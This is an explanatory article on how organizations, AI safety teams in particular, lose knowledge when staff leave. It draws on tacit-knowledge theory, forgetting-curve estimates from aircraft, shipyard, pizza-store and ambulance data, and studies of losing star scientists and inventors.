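# Knowledge loss from staff turnover in AI safety teams

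## Where a team's knowledge is kept

Knowledge loss from staff turnover is the decline in what an organization can do when experienced people leave and take with them skills, habits and working relationships that nobody wrote down. Turnover includes all departures from a team, whether by resignation, dismissal or reassignment, and the arrival of replacements. Researchers have studied the loss in factories, ambulance services, shops, laboratories and software projects. At companies that develop artificial intelligence, the issue has come up mainly with safety teams, which study, test or limit the dangers of a company's models. Many of these teams are small, much of their work is only a few years old, and a series of their senior members left between 2024 and 2026, especially at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

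In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a specialist in model evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do) resigns from a safety team. The company keeps the test code and the reports. Some months later, the specialist's successor runs the same tests on a new model. One score is much lower than in the last report, and the successor has to decide what the drop means. The specialist would have known that this test breaks when the model's answers run long, that a time limit caused an earlier low score, and that a particular engineer in another group could confirm this in five minutes. None of that is in the files, so the successor cannot tell which results to distrust.

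### Tacit and codified knowledge

An idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi explains the successor's trouble. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that a person can know how to ride a bicycle or swim and still be unable to tell how they keep their balance or stay afloat. A skilled person attends to a whole and relies on many small cues without attending to them, and on Polanyi's account, focusing wholly on a single cue destroys its meaning. So an expert who tries to list the cues often cannot.

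Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but has not written down and may be unable to put fully into words. Codified knowledge is what people have set down in documents, code, checklists or data that others can use. The distinction is central to the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka's theory of how organizations create knowledge. *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation* (Nonaka, 1994) describes codified knowledge as transmittable in formal, systematic language, and tacit knowledge as personal and rooted in a specific context. It divides tacit knowledge into a technical part (crafts and know-how) and a cognitive part (the working models and beliefs that shape how a person sees a situation). The evaluation specialist had both the know-how to get the tests to run and a sense of how models usually fail, which helped them notice when certain numbers looked wrong.

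The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge is not sharp. *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, a later paper on Nonaka's theory, places them on a continuum. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had already called tacitness a matter of degree in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They point out that words teach algebra better than carpentry, and carpentry better than gymnastics. How much people put into words also depends on their incentives. In emergencies, people on the ground have talked someone with no pilot's training through landing a small plane by radio.

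How much a company can save when someone leaves depends on where the knowledge falls along that line. Nobody wrote down the time limit that spoiled an earlier test run, but it would fit in one sentence, and an afternoon's handover would save it. A sense that a transcript, the record of a model's answers, looks odd is harder to pass on, and a how-to book is at best a starting point. Nelson and Winter describe instruction in a skill as largely disciplined practice, some of it supervised, with spoken teaching mainly in the form of criticism.

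### Routines and the other stores

Nelson and Winter treat a routine, a repeated pattern of work that several people carry out together, as the organization's counterpart to an individual's skill. Their central claim is that organizations "remember by doing", meaning that a firm stores its working knowledge mainly by carrying out its routines regularly. Most of the information is in the members' heads, but what one member knows is useful only in combination with what the others know. For example, a hand signal for "down a little more" is useless unless the crane operator can read it. Workplaces also develop a dialect that every newcomer has to learn, with local names for products and places and local meanings for words like "promptly".

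If using a routine preserves it, the routine weakens when it goes unused. Nelson and Winter write that a skill someone uses briefly every year or two lacks the smoothness and reliability of one they use five days a week. Drills can help, but they take time and are poorer practice than the real work.

Nelson and Winter had in mind large organizations that turn out visibly the same product or service over long periods, and they said that research and development laboratories do not fit neatly. A safety team is much closer to a laboratory than to a plant that makes hand tools, so their theory should apply best to the part of the team's work that repeats.

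Organizational memory is the wider term, covering everything from an organization's past that it can still use in its present work. In 1991, the organizational theorists James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson divided it among several stores. Galan (2023), in the two-part research review *Knowledge loss induced by organizational member turnover*, lists these as individual employees, culture, operating procedures, structure and the physical workplace, and adds stores outside the organization. In a study of government that the review covers, Stark and Head found that outside groups and even interested members of the public could recover policy lessons that officials had lost.

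For studying turnover, the most useful question about any place a team keeps knowledge is whether colleagues can still reach that knowledge after the person who first had it leaves. Argote (2011), in *Organizational learning research*, makes this part of the definition of organizational learning, and lists tools, routines, social networks and transactive memory (a group's shared sense of who knows what) as places where knowledge can remain available. This way of classifying where knowledge is kept goes back to a 2000 paper by Argote and Paul Ingram. Argote and Hora (2017), in *Organizational Learning and Management of Technology*, use a version in which knowledge is held in an organization's members, tasks and tools, and in the networks formed by combining them. The network of members and tasks, for example, shows who does what, and the network of members shows who turns to whom.

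In the invented case, the test code is a tool, and it survived the resignation. The team also had a routine, which was the order in which it ran the tests, read transcripts, argued over odd results and drafted the report. The successor can reconstruct some of that from the files. The specialist's acquaintance with the engineer in the other group was a link between members. The engineer still works there, but the successor does not know to ask. Knowledge is spread in the same way at companies outside AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough*, which draws on interviews at mostly Fortune 250 companies, places memory in employees' minds and relationships, in databases and file cabinets, and in work processes.

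### Kinds of exit

How much knowledge stays behind depends on how a person leaves, and Nelson and Winter mainly distinguish exits the organization expects from those it does not. If one employee is the only person with some important and peculiar piece of knowledge, an unexpected exit necessarily breaks the routine. The successor has to learn the job more or less from scratch, using whatever clues remain and advice from people in neighbouring roles. That advice is not fully trustworthy, because the neighbours may be using the gap to redefine the job in their own interest. If the exit is expected, the company can ask the leaver to train someone. How well this works depends on how tacit the knowledge is, whether the training period includes a fair sample of the work, and whether the leaver wants to pass the knowledge on.

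*Resignation* usually comes with some notice, so a handover is possible. The studies of only voluntary exits in Galan's first part mostly follow people who joined or founded a rival. Managers in those studies often could not predict who would leave or when, and the leavers were often unwilling to share what they knew. Shankar and colleagues, whom Galan cites, argue that the loss may be irreversible when someone joins a direct competitor.

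Because a *dismissal* is the company's decision, the company can in theory plan for it. In practice, the person leaving has little reason to spend the last days writing careful notes, and may lose access to the company's systems within hours. Mass layoffs can also remove people in neighbouring roles who would have given a successor hints.

*Reassignment* moves a person to other work inside the same company. Galan reports high turnover of this kind in firms organized around projects. Reassignment should be the mildest case, since the colleague can still answer questions. But the successor has to know what to ask, the colleague's new manager has other priorities, and unused skills fade.

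*Dissolution of a team* can combine all of these. Some members resign, some move to other groups, and the routine stops. Even if every member stays at the company, it can lose what the group could do together, because nobody carries out the routine and the members no longer supply each other's context. Mariano and colleagues, whose work Galan builds on, distinguish sudden knowledge loss from knowledge depreciation, which is gradual. Dissolving a team is likely to cause some of both.

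This rough ordering is an inference from Nelson and Winter's reasoning, and direct comparisons are limited. Galan's second part lists both the scale of departures and moves within an organization as topics that still need research.

### What a safety team does

AI safety teams have different names and responsibilities at different companies, but most of their work falls into six categories. Some of it is nearly the same each time, and some has to be worked out from scratch.

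| Task | What repeats | What is new each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations: testing models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | Running existing tests on each new model | Designing tests for new abilities; judging whether a low score reflects the model or a faulty test |
| Alignment research: finding ways to make models behave as intended, and to check that they do | Shared code and experimental set-ups | Nearly everything else |
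| Monitoring: watching models in use for misuse or misbehaviour | Reading and sorting alerts | Recognizing a pattern that no alert covers |
| Incident investigation: finding out why something went wrong | Collecting logs, writing up the event | The cause |
| Risk frameworks: written rules for rating severe risks and choosing protections, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Going through the rules before a release | Applying a threshold to a case that its drafters did not foresee |
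| System cards: the reports that companies publish with their models on safety tests and results | Format and standard passages | Deciding what the results mean and which doubts to state |

Some teams also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of a safety case is judgement about what the evidence does not cover.

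The line between repeated and new work is not sharp. An evaluation may use the same code every time, but the model under test is different, and a more capable model can break a test in ways its predecessor never did. Some repeated work is also done more often than the rest. Monitoring goes on every day, so the people who do it stay in practice. A full round of tests for a system card comes only with a major release, and a team may go months between rounds. By Nelson and Winter's reasoning, a team is more likely to forget how to run these tests than how to monitor, and someone who knew how is more likely to have left between rounds.

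### Where the evidence comes from

Galan's review is a good guide to the amount and kind of research on this subject. Galan took 3,182 articles from 2000 to 2020 that mentioned knowledge loss or related terms, filtered them by journal, topic and method, then checked reference lists and ran a second search for 2021 and 2022. This left 91 empirical studies of loss through turnover, covering 40 countries. Of these, 48 are qualitative, 24 are quantitative and 19 mix methods. Most of the qualitative studies (34) are case studies, only one of which followed its organization over time. Among the quantitative studies, 14 rely mainly on surveys and seven use existing data sets. Much of this literature therefore relies on what managers and staff told researchers, which is good evidence of how a loss happens but weaker evidence of how large it is.

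Most of the studies report harm, including lower productivity, disrupted operations and lost relationships, but a few found gains in productivity or learning. Studies in the review suggest that smaller organizations suffer more, plausibly because each person holds a larger share of what the organization knows. They also suggest that firms with standardized products suffer less than firms whose products differ from one another. Both findings are worrying for a safety team. Most authors hold that losing critical employees does the most damage, but Starke and colleagues found no support for that.

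Galan's review rarely treats research teams as a separate group. The closest group it covers is product development teams, where departures led to design faults, lost time and failed innovations. Only seven of the 91 articles appeared in innovation and research policy journals, and the articles covered large organizations more than small ones. In the second part of the review, Galan recommends that future studies distinguish between kinds of leaver, including research and development managers and specialists. Galan also calls for research on organizations that must run almost without error, and on how the damage from a departure depends on when in the product cycle it happens. Both would be directly relevant to teams that test AI models before release.

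Galan's selection rules also left out some of the strongest evidence. The review included only articles published from 2000 onward in ranked business journals, and no conference papers, where much research on software projects appears. The cut-off date excludes the studies Argote cites on whether an organization's knowledge persists or decays, by Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) in industrial settings and Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) in franchises. Those studies estimated the loss from production records, not from people's own estimates of how much they had forgotten.

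## How fast organizations forget

Economists who estimate forgetting from production records begin with the learning curve. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that the labour, materials and overhead needed to build an aircraft fell as a factory built more of them. Engineers came to speak of a "20 percent learning curve", in which the inputs needed for the next aircraft fall by 20 percent each time a factory doubles the total number it has built. If the tenth plane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the twentieth should take 80,000 and the fortieth 64,000.

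The usual formula is

hours per unit = A × E⁻ᵇ

where A is the hours that the first unit takes, E is experience and b sets how steep the curve is. A 20 percent curve has a b of 0.32. In the traditional version, E is the number of units built so far. A plane from fifteen years ago then counts as much as one from last month, and hours per plane can only fall. The economist Lanier Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), found it hard to imagine that the 747s Boeing built in the early 1970s mattered as much to its costs as those it built in the early 1990s, since few workers from the earlier period were likely to be there still.

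### The forgetting equation

Argote, Beckman and Epple proposed a version in 1990 in which experience wears away:

Eₜ = λEₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Eₜ is the stock of experience in the current period, Eₜ₋₁ is the stock in the previous period, and qₜ is new output. λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that carries over. If λ is 1, nothing is lost and the equation gives the traditional curve. If λ is below 1, the organization forgets a share 1 − λ of its old stock every period.

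A workshop with 100 units of experience and a λ of 0.9 a month keeps 90 of those units after one month. If it makes 10 units that month, its experience stays at 100. If it makes only 5, its experience falls to 95 and it becomes slightly less productive, even though it is still working. If it makes nothing for a year, it keeps 0.9 to the twelfth power of its experience, or 28 units. It has then lost 72 percent of its experience, but its productivity falls by less than that. On a 20 percent learning curve, it would need about 50 percent more labour per unit than before, and on a flatter curve it would need less extra labour.

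When output is steady, the stock of experience stops growing once new output only replaces what the workshop forgets. Benkard points out that the resulting curve looks much like an ordinary learning curve, except that it levels off. This may be why economists who studied military aircraft, which manufacturers usually built on a smooth schedule, found support for the traditional learning curve. Forgetting is much easier to detect where output has risen and fallen.

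λ on its own gives no hint of the cause. Workers may be out of practice, they may have left, or the company may have failed to keep records. Turnover is one explanation among several, and the early studies could not isolate it.

### Ships, pizzas and aircraft

Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated how fast experience was lost in the American yards that built ships such as the Liberty cargo ship during the Second World War. A blog post, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes the complexity researcher César Hidalgo as saying they estimated a loss of about 15 to 25 percent a month. At that rate, a yard that built nothing for a year would keep between 3 and 14 percent of its experience.

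That estimate has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records in the US National Archives that were detailed enough to account for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more hours per ship, and a model that ignores the switch would count the extra hours as forgetting. Thompson's rates were much lower than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". Later writers cite different figures from the paper. Hidalgo gives a loss of 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave 48 to 69 percent of the knowledge after a year. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, say the paper found that 35 percent survives after a year, a loss of about 8 percent a month. Thompson tried several forms of the learning curve, and the two figures may come from different ones.

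The fastest forgetting in this literature was found in pizza stores. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, all in the same chain and owned by ten franchisees. The cost of each pizza fell as a store gained experience, but the experience depreciated rapidly. David and Brachet put the share that survives a year at 5 percent, and suggest high staff turnover as a possible reason.

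Benkard had unusually good data for detecting forgetting. Lockheed supplied the direct labour hours for individual L-1011 TriStars, a wide-body airliner of which it built 250 between 1970 and 1984. Demand was so erratic that yearly output ranged from 4 to 42 planes. As a traditional learning curve predicts, hours per plane fell at first, reaching a low of 226,000 at plane 112, about a sixth of the first plane's total. They then rose, which such a curve cannot explain.

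Benkard tested explanations for the rise that didn't involve forgetting. Neither the cost of changing the production rate nor a strike in late 1977 accounted for it. The best alternative was that building two versions of the plane side by side made both more expensive, but this didn't fit the start of the rise or its later peak. Adding one parameter that let experience decay cut the model's squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9.

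In Benkard's preferred version, λ is 0.96 a month, so 61 percent of experience remains after a year. That version also allows for the fact that only about 70 percent of what workers learned on the older TriStar carried over to a new one with a shorter fuselage. Without this allowance, λ was 0.952, which leaves 55 percent after a year, because some of the effect of switching to the new plane was counted as forgetting.

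The TriStar data cover the whole company, not individual workers, so Benkard could not tell how much of the loss came from people leaving and how much from people forgetting what they had learned. Lockheed's union contract suggests that moves inside the company mattered too. Senior workers could claim better jobs that opened up and displace junior colleagues in a layoff. One opening could lead to as many as ten job changes, and the company had to retrain people who had never left.

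Benkard also simulated other production schedules. If Lockheed had built one version of the plane at 40 a year, it would have needed about 325,000 hours per plane on average, compared with 374,000 at 20 a year. The number of planes is the same in both cases, but the faster schedule leaves less time to forget between them.

| Setting | Estimate by | Loss per period | Experience left after a year without output |
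| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wartime ships | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15–25% a month | 3–14% |
| Wartime ships, new data | Thompson | 3–8% a month in later accounts; possibly zero | 35–69%, or all of it |
| Pizza stores | Darr, Argote and Epple | about 6% a week | 5% |
| Airliners | Benkard | 4% a month | 61% |
| Ambulance companies | David and Brachet | 30% a quarter | 24% |

The last column gives experience. How much losing it affects performance depends on the slope of the learning curve. Benkard's curve was steep, and doubling the stock of experience cut labour by 35 to 40 percent.

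### Leavers, stayers and newcomers

Without records on individuals, a researcher has to combine everyone's past work into one stock. This assumes that the past work of someone who left last year contributes as much to today's performance as that of someone who stayed, and that a newcomer's work adds as much as a veteran's. David and Brachet could drop both assumptions because they had records of which paramedic went out on each ambulance run.

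Their data cover ambulance calls in Mississippi for injuries such as those from car crashes, falls and assaults. They used about 613,000 runs from 1991 to 2005 to build each paramedic's history, and measured performance on runs from 2001 to 2005, the years with detailed medical records. Their measure of performance was the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Shorter times are generally better for injured patients.

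They divide a company's experience among three groups of people:

- *Stayers* keep a share λ of their past experience from one quarter to the next, and add all their new runs to it.
- *Leavers* are gone, but the company keeps a share γ (gamma) of their past experience each quarter.
- *Newcomers* add their first runs, each worth μ (mu) times a veteran's run.

The company's stock is the sum:

E = λ × (stayers' past experience) + stayers' new runs + γ × (leavers' past experience) + μ × (newcomers' runs)

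If γ equals λ and μ equals 1, this reduces to the older equation. If γ is below λ, the company loses more when a paramedic leaves than when the same person stays and gradually gets less skilled.

David and Brachet's main estimates are 0.771 for λ and 0.369 for γ. In their sample, the average paramedic had past experience worth about 209 runs. If that paramedic stays, 161 of those runs remain a quarter later, and 48 are lost to skill decay. If the paramedic leaves, only 77 remain, so the company loses another 84 to the departure. Turnover therefore accounts for 84 of the 132 runs lost, or 64 percent. David and Brachet report 62 percent because they estimated μ at 1.34, meaning that a newcomer's run added about a third more than a veteran's, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from 1. Even if μ were exactly 1, a new hire would not make up for the past experience lost when the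 previous paramedic left.

They summarize this as turnover having twice the effect of skill decay, though the ratio of their two estimates, 0.402 to 0.229, is closer to 1.8. The gap widens with time. After a year, an employee who stayed but did no new runs would keep about 35 percent of their original experience, while the company would keep about 2 percent of a leaver's.

The design is strong because dispatchers send the nearest available ambulance, so experienced crews do not systematically get easier patients. David and Brachet also ran their model on the time between the call and dispatch, which paramedics cannot affect, and found no sign of learning or forgetting there.

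The two-to-one ratio is less certain than the finding that both effects exist. It comes from the version with the most controls, in which David and Brachet compare each contract area (a county or city served by one ambulance company) with itself over time. Without controls, the same comparison shows roughly equal effects for turnover and skill decay. The effects are also about equal, at 0.340 and 0.347, when they compare different areas with full controls. Comparing each area with itself is the better method, since rural companies tend to be small and have longer drives, which can skew comparisons between areas. Still, it is safer to conclude that turnover's effect is at least as large as that of skill decay than that it is twice as large.

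The effect on patients was also small. Paramedics with 50 percent more experience finished a 36-minute run about 40 seconds faster, and each additional day since a paramedic's last injury call added about one second. In the estimates for individual paramedics, doubling experience shortened a run by about 2.5 percent. Much of a run is driving, so there is less to learn than on an aircraft assembly line. An ambulance company can lose three quarters of its experience in a year and slow down by only a few percent.

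Experience was also quite specific to the work. Responding to medical emergencies such as strokes and heart attacks did not make paramedics detectably faster with injuries, although the same people handled both. Similarly, in Benkard's study, only 70 percent of experience carried over between two versions of the same airliner.

Economists without individual records have tried to account for turnover by adding a company's hiring and separation rates to their models. David and Brachet found these rates uninformative in the ambulance data once they made comparisons within areas. A company that replaces its best paramedic has the same turnover rate as one that replaces a recent recruit. Studies that relied on turnover rates may therefore have underestimated how much companies lose when staff leave.

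David and Brachet could credit each run to a particular crew, so they caution against applying their numbers to work that people do jointly. Most of an AI safety team's work is joint in this sense.

### Decay without turnover

When a skilled person returns after months away, any loss of skill is decay without turnover. This decay is hard to measure in most jobs because people who take long breaks differ from people who don't. The US military provides something close to an experiment, because it assigns doctors to combat deployments in a way that is nearly random with respect to their ability, and the deployments interrupt their normal practice for varying lengths of time.

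Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab (2026), in *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, found that the rate at which patients had to return to hospital rose by 48 percent in the first two months after a surgeon resumed practice. Surgeons were back at their earlier level within six months. Obstetricians took longer, performing more caesarean sections than before for up to nine months, which the economists interpret as a deeper change in clinical judgement.

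The 48 percent is much larger than any effect in the ambulance data, although readmissions and slow ambulance runs are not directly comparable. Some of it may be due to the deployment itself, since doctors may come home tired or under strain, and random assignment cannot separate that from lack of practice. But Fitzgerald and colleagues also found that doubling a surgeon's recent volume of procedures cut readmissions by 17 percent, and doubling an obstetrician's cut caesarean sections by 11 percent.

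The main difference between skill decay and turnover is that a person can recover a decayed skill. A surgeon who comes back rusty relearns the skill within months, but when a surgeon leaves for good, the hospital has to find or train someone else.

### The case against large forgetting rates

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argued that earlier economists had overstated forgetting because they left other causes of high costs out of their models. In the 1980s, Nickelsburg and Pilarski were economists at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, where they analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner.

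*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a study that used two kinds of evidence, the first of which came from strikes. Managers and supervisors keep the production line running during a strike, so the organization should retain its knowledge even if individual workers get rusty. At both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. In an earlier paper on commercial aircraft manufacturing, *Do Industrial Relations Affect Plant Performance?*, Kleiner, Leonard and Pilarski (2002) had estimated that production recovered within one to four months of strikes and slowdowns.

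The 2012 paper then added three things to the usual cost model: parts shortages, strikes, and the number of aircraft already in service that were grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline that needs a spare part may insist that the manufacturer take it from an unfinished plane. With these variables, the model tracked MD-80 costs closely, including a rise when output was increasing, and forgetting explained little. Lockheed's data on parts shortages for the TriStar were not available, so the economists used a substitute measure. The estimated effect of forgetting shrank there too. They concluded that forgetting is real but much less important than earlier work had suggested.

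The strikes are weaker evidence against Benkard's model than they seem. With a λ of 0.96 and Benkard's learning curve, a complete three-month halt would raise the hours per plane by only about 8 percent, so a slight rise is roughly what the model predicts. The speed of the recovery is harder to reconcile with the model, because on the same figures most of that 8 percent would remain six months after production resumed.

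The point about parts shortages is stronger. Benkard had tested the 1977 strike and found that it did not explain the TriStar's rising costs, but had no data on shortages. Parts are most likely to run short when a factory speeds up after a slump, which is also when a forgetting model predicts high costs. This makes the two explanations hard to tell apart in the TriStar data, especially when shortages are measured indirectly. It is reasonable to treat Benkard's forgetting rate of 4 percent a month as an upper limit for aircraft, and the true rate could be well below it.

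Thompson's reanalysis similarly weakens the original shipyard estimate. Neither objection applies to the pizza stores, but that estimate also comes from store-level records, and something else that raised costs in those 36 stores could have inflated it.

The ambulance results are much less open to this objection. No supplier can hold up an ambulance run the way a missing part holds up an airliner, and the check on dispatch times would probably have picked up a company-wide problem unrelated to the crews. The study of military doctors does not depend on a model of production costs, since its comparison comes from the timing of deployments.

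The strike evidence also has little bearing on turnover. Strikers mostly return to the same jobs at the same plant, so a strike is more like a surgeon's deployment than a resignation. Quick recovery after a strike is a good sign for workers who return after a few months away, but it is almost no help in estimating how long a company would take to replace them.

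## Losing a leading expert

The average effect of turnover across a workforce is a poor guide to the effect of losing one outstanding person. Comparing a team's output before and after a leading member resigns can be misleading, because the reason for the resignation may itself affect output. A researcher may leave because the project is failing or because management has lost interest in the subject, and either would lower the team's output even if nobody had left. Colleagues also see many resignations coming and adjust before the official date. Economists have therefore studied departures that had nothing to do with how the work was going, specifically those caused by sudden deaths and a political purge.

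### Deaths and dismissals as evidence

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) began with 10,349 eminent American life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. The economists read the obituaries and excluded 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming, which left 112. On average, these scientists died at 57, with about 140 papers and 47 coauthors on American medical faculties. The economists then matched nearly every surviving coauthor with someone at a similar career stage, with a similar publishing record, whose eminent collaborator did not die.

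Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied ordinary inventors instead of stars. They linked US patent and tax records for more than 750,000 inventors and identified 4,714 suitable cases of inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each to a living inventor with the same year of birth and number of patent applications, and assigned the match an imaginary date of death. They then compared people who had shared a patent with an inventor who died to people who had shared one with a living match. The two groups' earnings and patents followed similar trends until the real or imaginary death and then diverged. The records don't include cause of death, so the economists repeated the analysis without inventors who had ever claimed tax deductions for high medical costs, and the results held.

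In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants, including university staff, who had even one Jewish grandparent or whom it considered politically unreliable. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, listed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938 and identified 141 who lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, between 13 and 18 percent of those in each subject. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians but none of its chemists, and many departments lost nobody, so the unaffected departments can serve as the comparison. Most of the posts stayed vacant for years, partly because the German states did not want to pay both a new professor's salary and the old one's pension.

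These exits were more disruptive than most resignations because the leavers had no time to hand over their work and colleagues could not call them later with questions. Even the German scientists who emigrated hardly ever worked again with colleagues who had stayed. The estimates are therefore more likely to overstate than understate the loss from an ordinary resignation by an equally good person, unless that person takes others along.

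| People who lost a colleague | Comparison group | Fall in output | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,267 coauthors of eminent US life scientists | Coauthors of eminent scientists who lived | 5–8% fewer papers, adjusted for journal quality | No recovery |
| 14,150 co-inventors of US inventors | 13,350 co-inventors of similar inventors who lived | After eight years, 15% fewer patents, adjusted for citations, and 4% lower earnings | Larger after four years than before |
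| German scientists who had recently published with a dismissed colleague | Scientists who lost no coauthor | 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, adjusted for citations | Some recovery by 1938 |
| German scientists whose department lost members | Scientists in departments that lost nobody | None detectable | – |

### How long the damage takes to appear

The fall in the life scientists' output became statistically significant only three to four years after the death, and it kept growing. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that until then, coauthors were still using up the star's last ideas. Many coauthors would also not have felt the absence until their next grant application, since American medical research grants typically run for three to five years. Grief would instead have caused a sharp drop and then a recovery.

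The inventors' earnings and patents also fell gradually. As Jaravel and colleagues point out, it usually takes more than a year to invent something and file for a patent, and people keep earning from earlier inventions in the meantime. In technologies where patenting is quick, the drop came much sooner, and it still lasted. A manager who checked on either group a year after the death would probably have noticed little change.

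Many of the ties in these studies were weak. Half of the life scientists had written only one paper with the star, and on average nine years had passed since the last joint paper. An 8 percent fall is large for such weak ties, and for most of these coauthors, a joint project interrupted by the death cannot explain it.

Azoulay and colleagues estimate that coauthors of the most-cited quarter of stars lost about 11 percent of their output. Coauthors of the other stars lost about 3 percent, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two groups is only weakly significant, so it is a hint that a star's eminence matters. The amount of grant money the star had raised made no detectable difference.

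Losing a collaborator who is not a star can also do harm. Jaravel and colleagues found significant losses for surviving inventors when the inventor who died had been in the same earnings band, which they used as a rough measure of seniority. The loss grew with the seniority of the person who died, and there was no significant loss when that person had earned less than the survivor. A team can thus expect to lose more when its lead leaves than when a junior member does, but losing any strong peer is likely to do some harm.

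### Colleagues who never worked together

Waldinger expected scientists' work to suffer when good colleagues were dismissed from their department, but found that it did not. The dismissed physicists were 14 percent of German physicists but produced 39 percent of the field's citation-weighted output. The physicists who remained published about as much as those in departments that had lost nobody. In chemistry, Waldinger could rule out a drop of more than about 3 percent in each remaining colleague's output after the loss of an average Nobel laureate.

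The results for mathematics and physics deserve more caution. In mathematics, the data could not rule out a fall of about 16 percent after the loss of one of the top 20 researchers. In physics, the paper count omits the leading German journal, the *Zeitschrift für Physik*, because the database Waldinger used did not cover it after 1927. Chemistry has neither problem. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), still concludes that even very good scientists do not affect the productivity of their local peers.

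American data support the same conclusion. Jaravel and colleagues looked at 13,828 inventors who had worked for the same employer as an inventor who died but had never shared a patent with that person. These coworkers' earnings did not fall, and they filed slightly more patents than before, possibly because the death opened up promotions or freed resources inside the firm. People who had shared a patent with one of the dead inventor's co-inventors, but never with the inventor, also had no measurable losses.

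So the damage seems to spread through joint work, and just working near a brilliant colleague adds little to an established researcher's output. German university departments were barely teams in this sense, since only about 4 percent of their physicists' papers and 5 percent of their chemists' had another faculty member of the same university as a coauthor. Scientists found their collaborators elsewhere, through letters, conferences and visits. Among the American life scientists, only about one in eight coauthors worked at the star's institution, and they lost no more than those who worked far away.

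Junior researchers are an exception. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* concludes that faculty quality was very important for a department's doctoral students, who did not yet have a professional network outside the university. According to Clarivate, students in departments that lost professors did worse on measures such as the chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal. Azoulay and colleagues found a similar pattern among faculty: the loss was larger for younger coauthors and indistinguishable from zero for those more than 25 years into their careers.

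Losing an expert can also harm an institution even if its remaining members stay as productive as before. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists caused a lasting drop in an institution's output of 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies). Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment caused a temporary drop of 0.05 standard deviations. The loss of stars did far more damage than other losses because stars attract other good scientists. The remaining professors could therefore each publish as much as before while the department got weaker as good candidates went elsewhere.

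### What collaborators lose

Jaravel and colleagues attribute most of the inventors' loss to *team-specific capital*, the part of people's productivity that exists only when they work with particular colleagues. It includes knowing how a partner thinks, what they are good at and how to divide a problem with them. The main evidence is that the loss was largest among close partners. On average, the dead inventor had worked on about half of the survivor's patents. Each additional ten percentage points of shared patents added about $750 a year to the survivor's loss, which averaged about $3,900.

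Most of the fall was also in joint work. The number of patents per survivor fell by about 9 percent on average over the years after the death, but by about 3 percent when the economists excluded patents that listed the deceased. This suggests that survivors still did reasonably well on their own or with others, but had lost a productive partnership and could not quickly build another.

A partnership might be hard to rebuild because good partners are rare and the survivor has to search for another match, or because two people become good partners by working together, which takes time. Jaravel and colleagues tested the search explanation by looking at inventors whose employer had many other local inventors in the same technology. These inventors found new partners faster, but their earnings and patents fell just as much as other survivors'. A newly found partner was evidently not yet an equal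 replacement.

The evidence fit the time explanation better. The loss roughly doubled with every four more years between the first joint patent application and the death, and the effect of additional years did not level off. The economists counted from the first joint application and ignored when the pair had last worked together, because pairs who get on well tend to keep working together. This only partly solves the problem, since people who meet early in their careers may also be better matched. But the result held with controls for the survivor's age, and together with the evidence on finding new partners, it is good evidence that people build up most of this capital on the job.

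Azoulay and colleagues, by contrast, doubted that a lost partnership was the main problem for the life scientists they studied. Close and recent coauthors lost slightly more than others, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. Papers that coauthors wrote without the star also fell, by about 5 percent. The study found no sign that coauthors had lost an influential patron either. The star's links to the panels that award medical research grants made no difference, nor did having trained in the star's laboratory.

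The quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's saw their output fall by a further 11 to 12 percent, on top of the 6 to 7 percent that the others lost. Coauthors who had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of a long author list, and who may hardly have met them, had no net loss. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that everyone working on related problems lost a source of ideas. They add that another group of scientists might expand to replace the one that shrinks, so a loss to the star's collaborators is not necessarily a loss to science.

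The two explanations probably fit different kinds of work. Professors mostly run their own laboratories and can use a star's insight in a project that doesn't involve the star. Inventors' output depends more on the joint project. The coauthors Waldinger studied fall somewhere in between. Output fell only for scientists who had published with the dismissed colleague within the previous four years, which fits a lost partnership. But their output without that colleague fell too, which suggests that they had also lost someone to discuss their other work with.

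### What experts can take with them

An expert who leaves may also lose something, and how much they lose matters to any company hoping to fill a gap by hiring a star from elsewhere. It also matters for judging the researchers who moved between AI labs.

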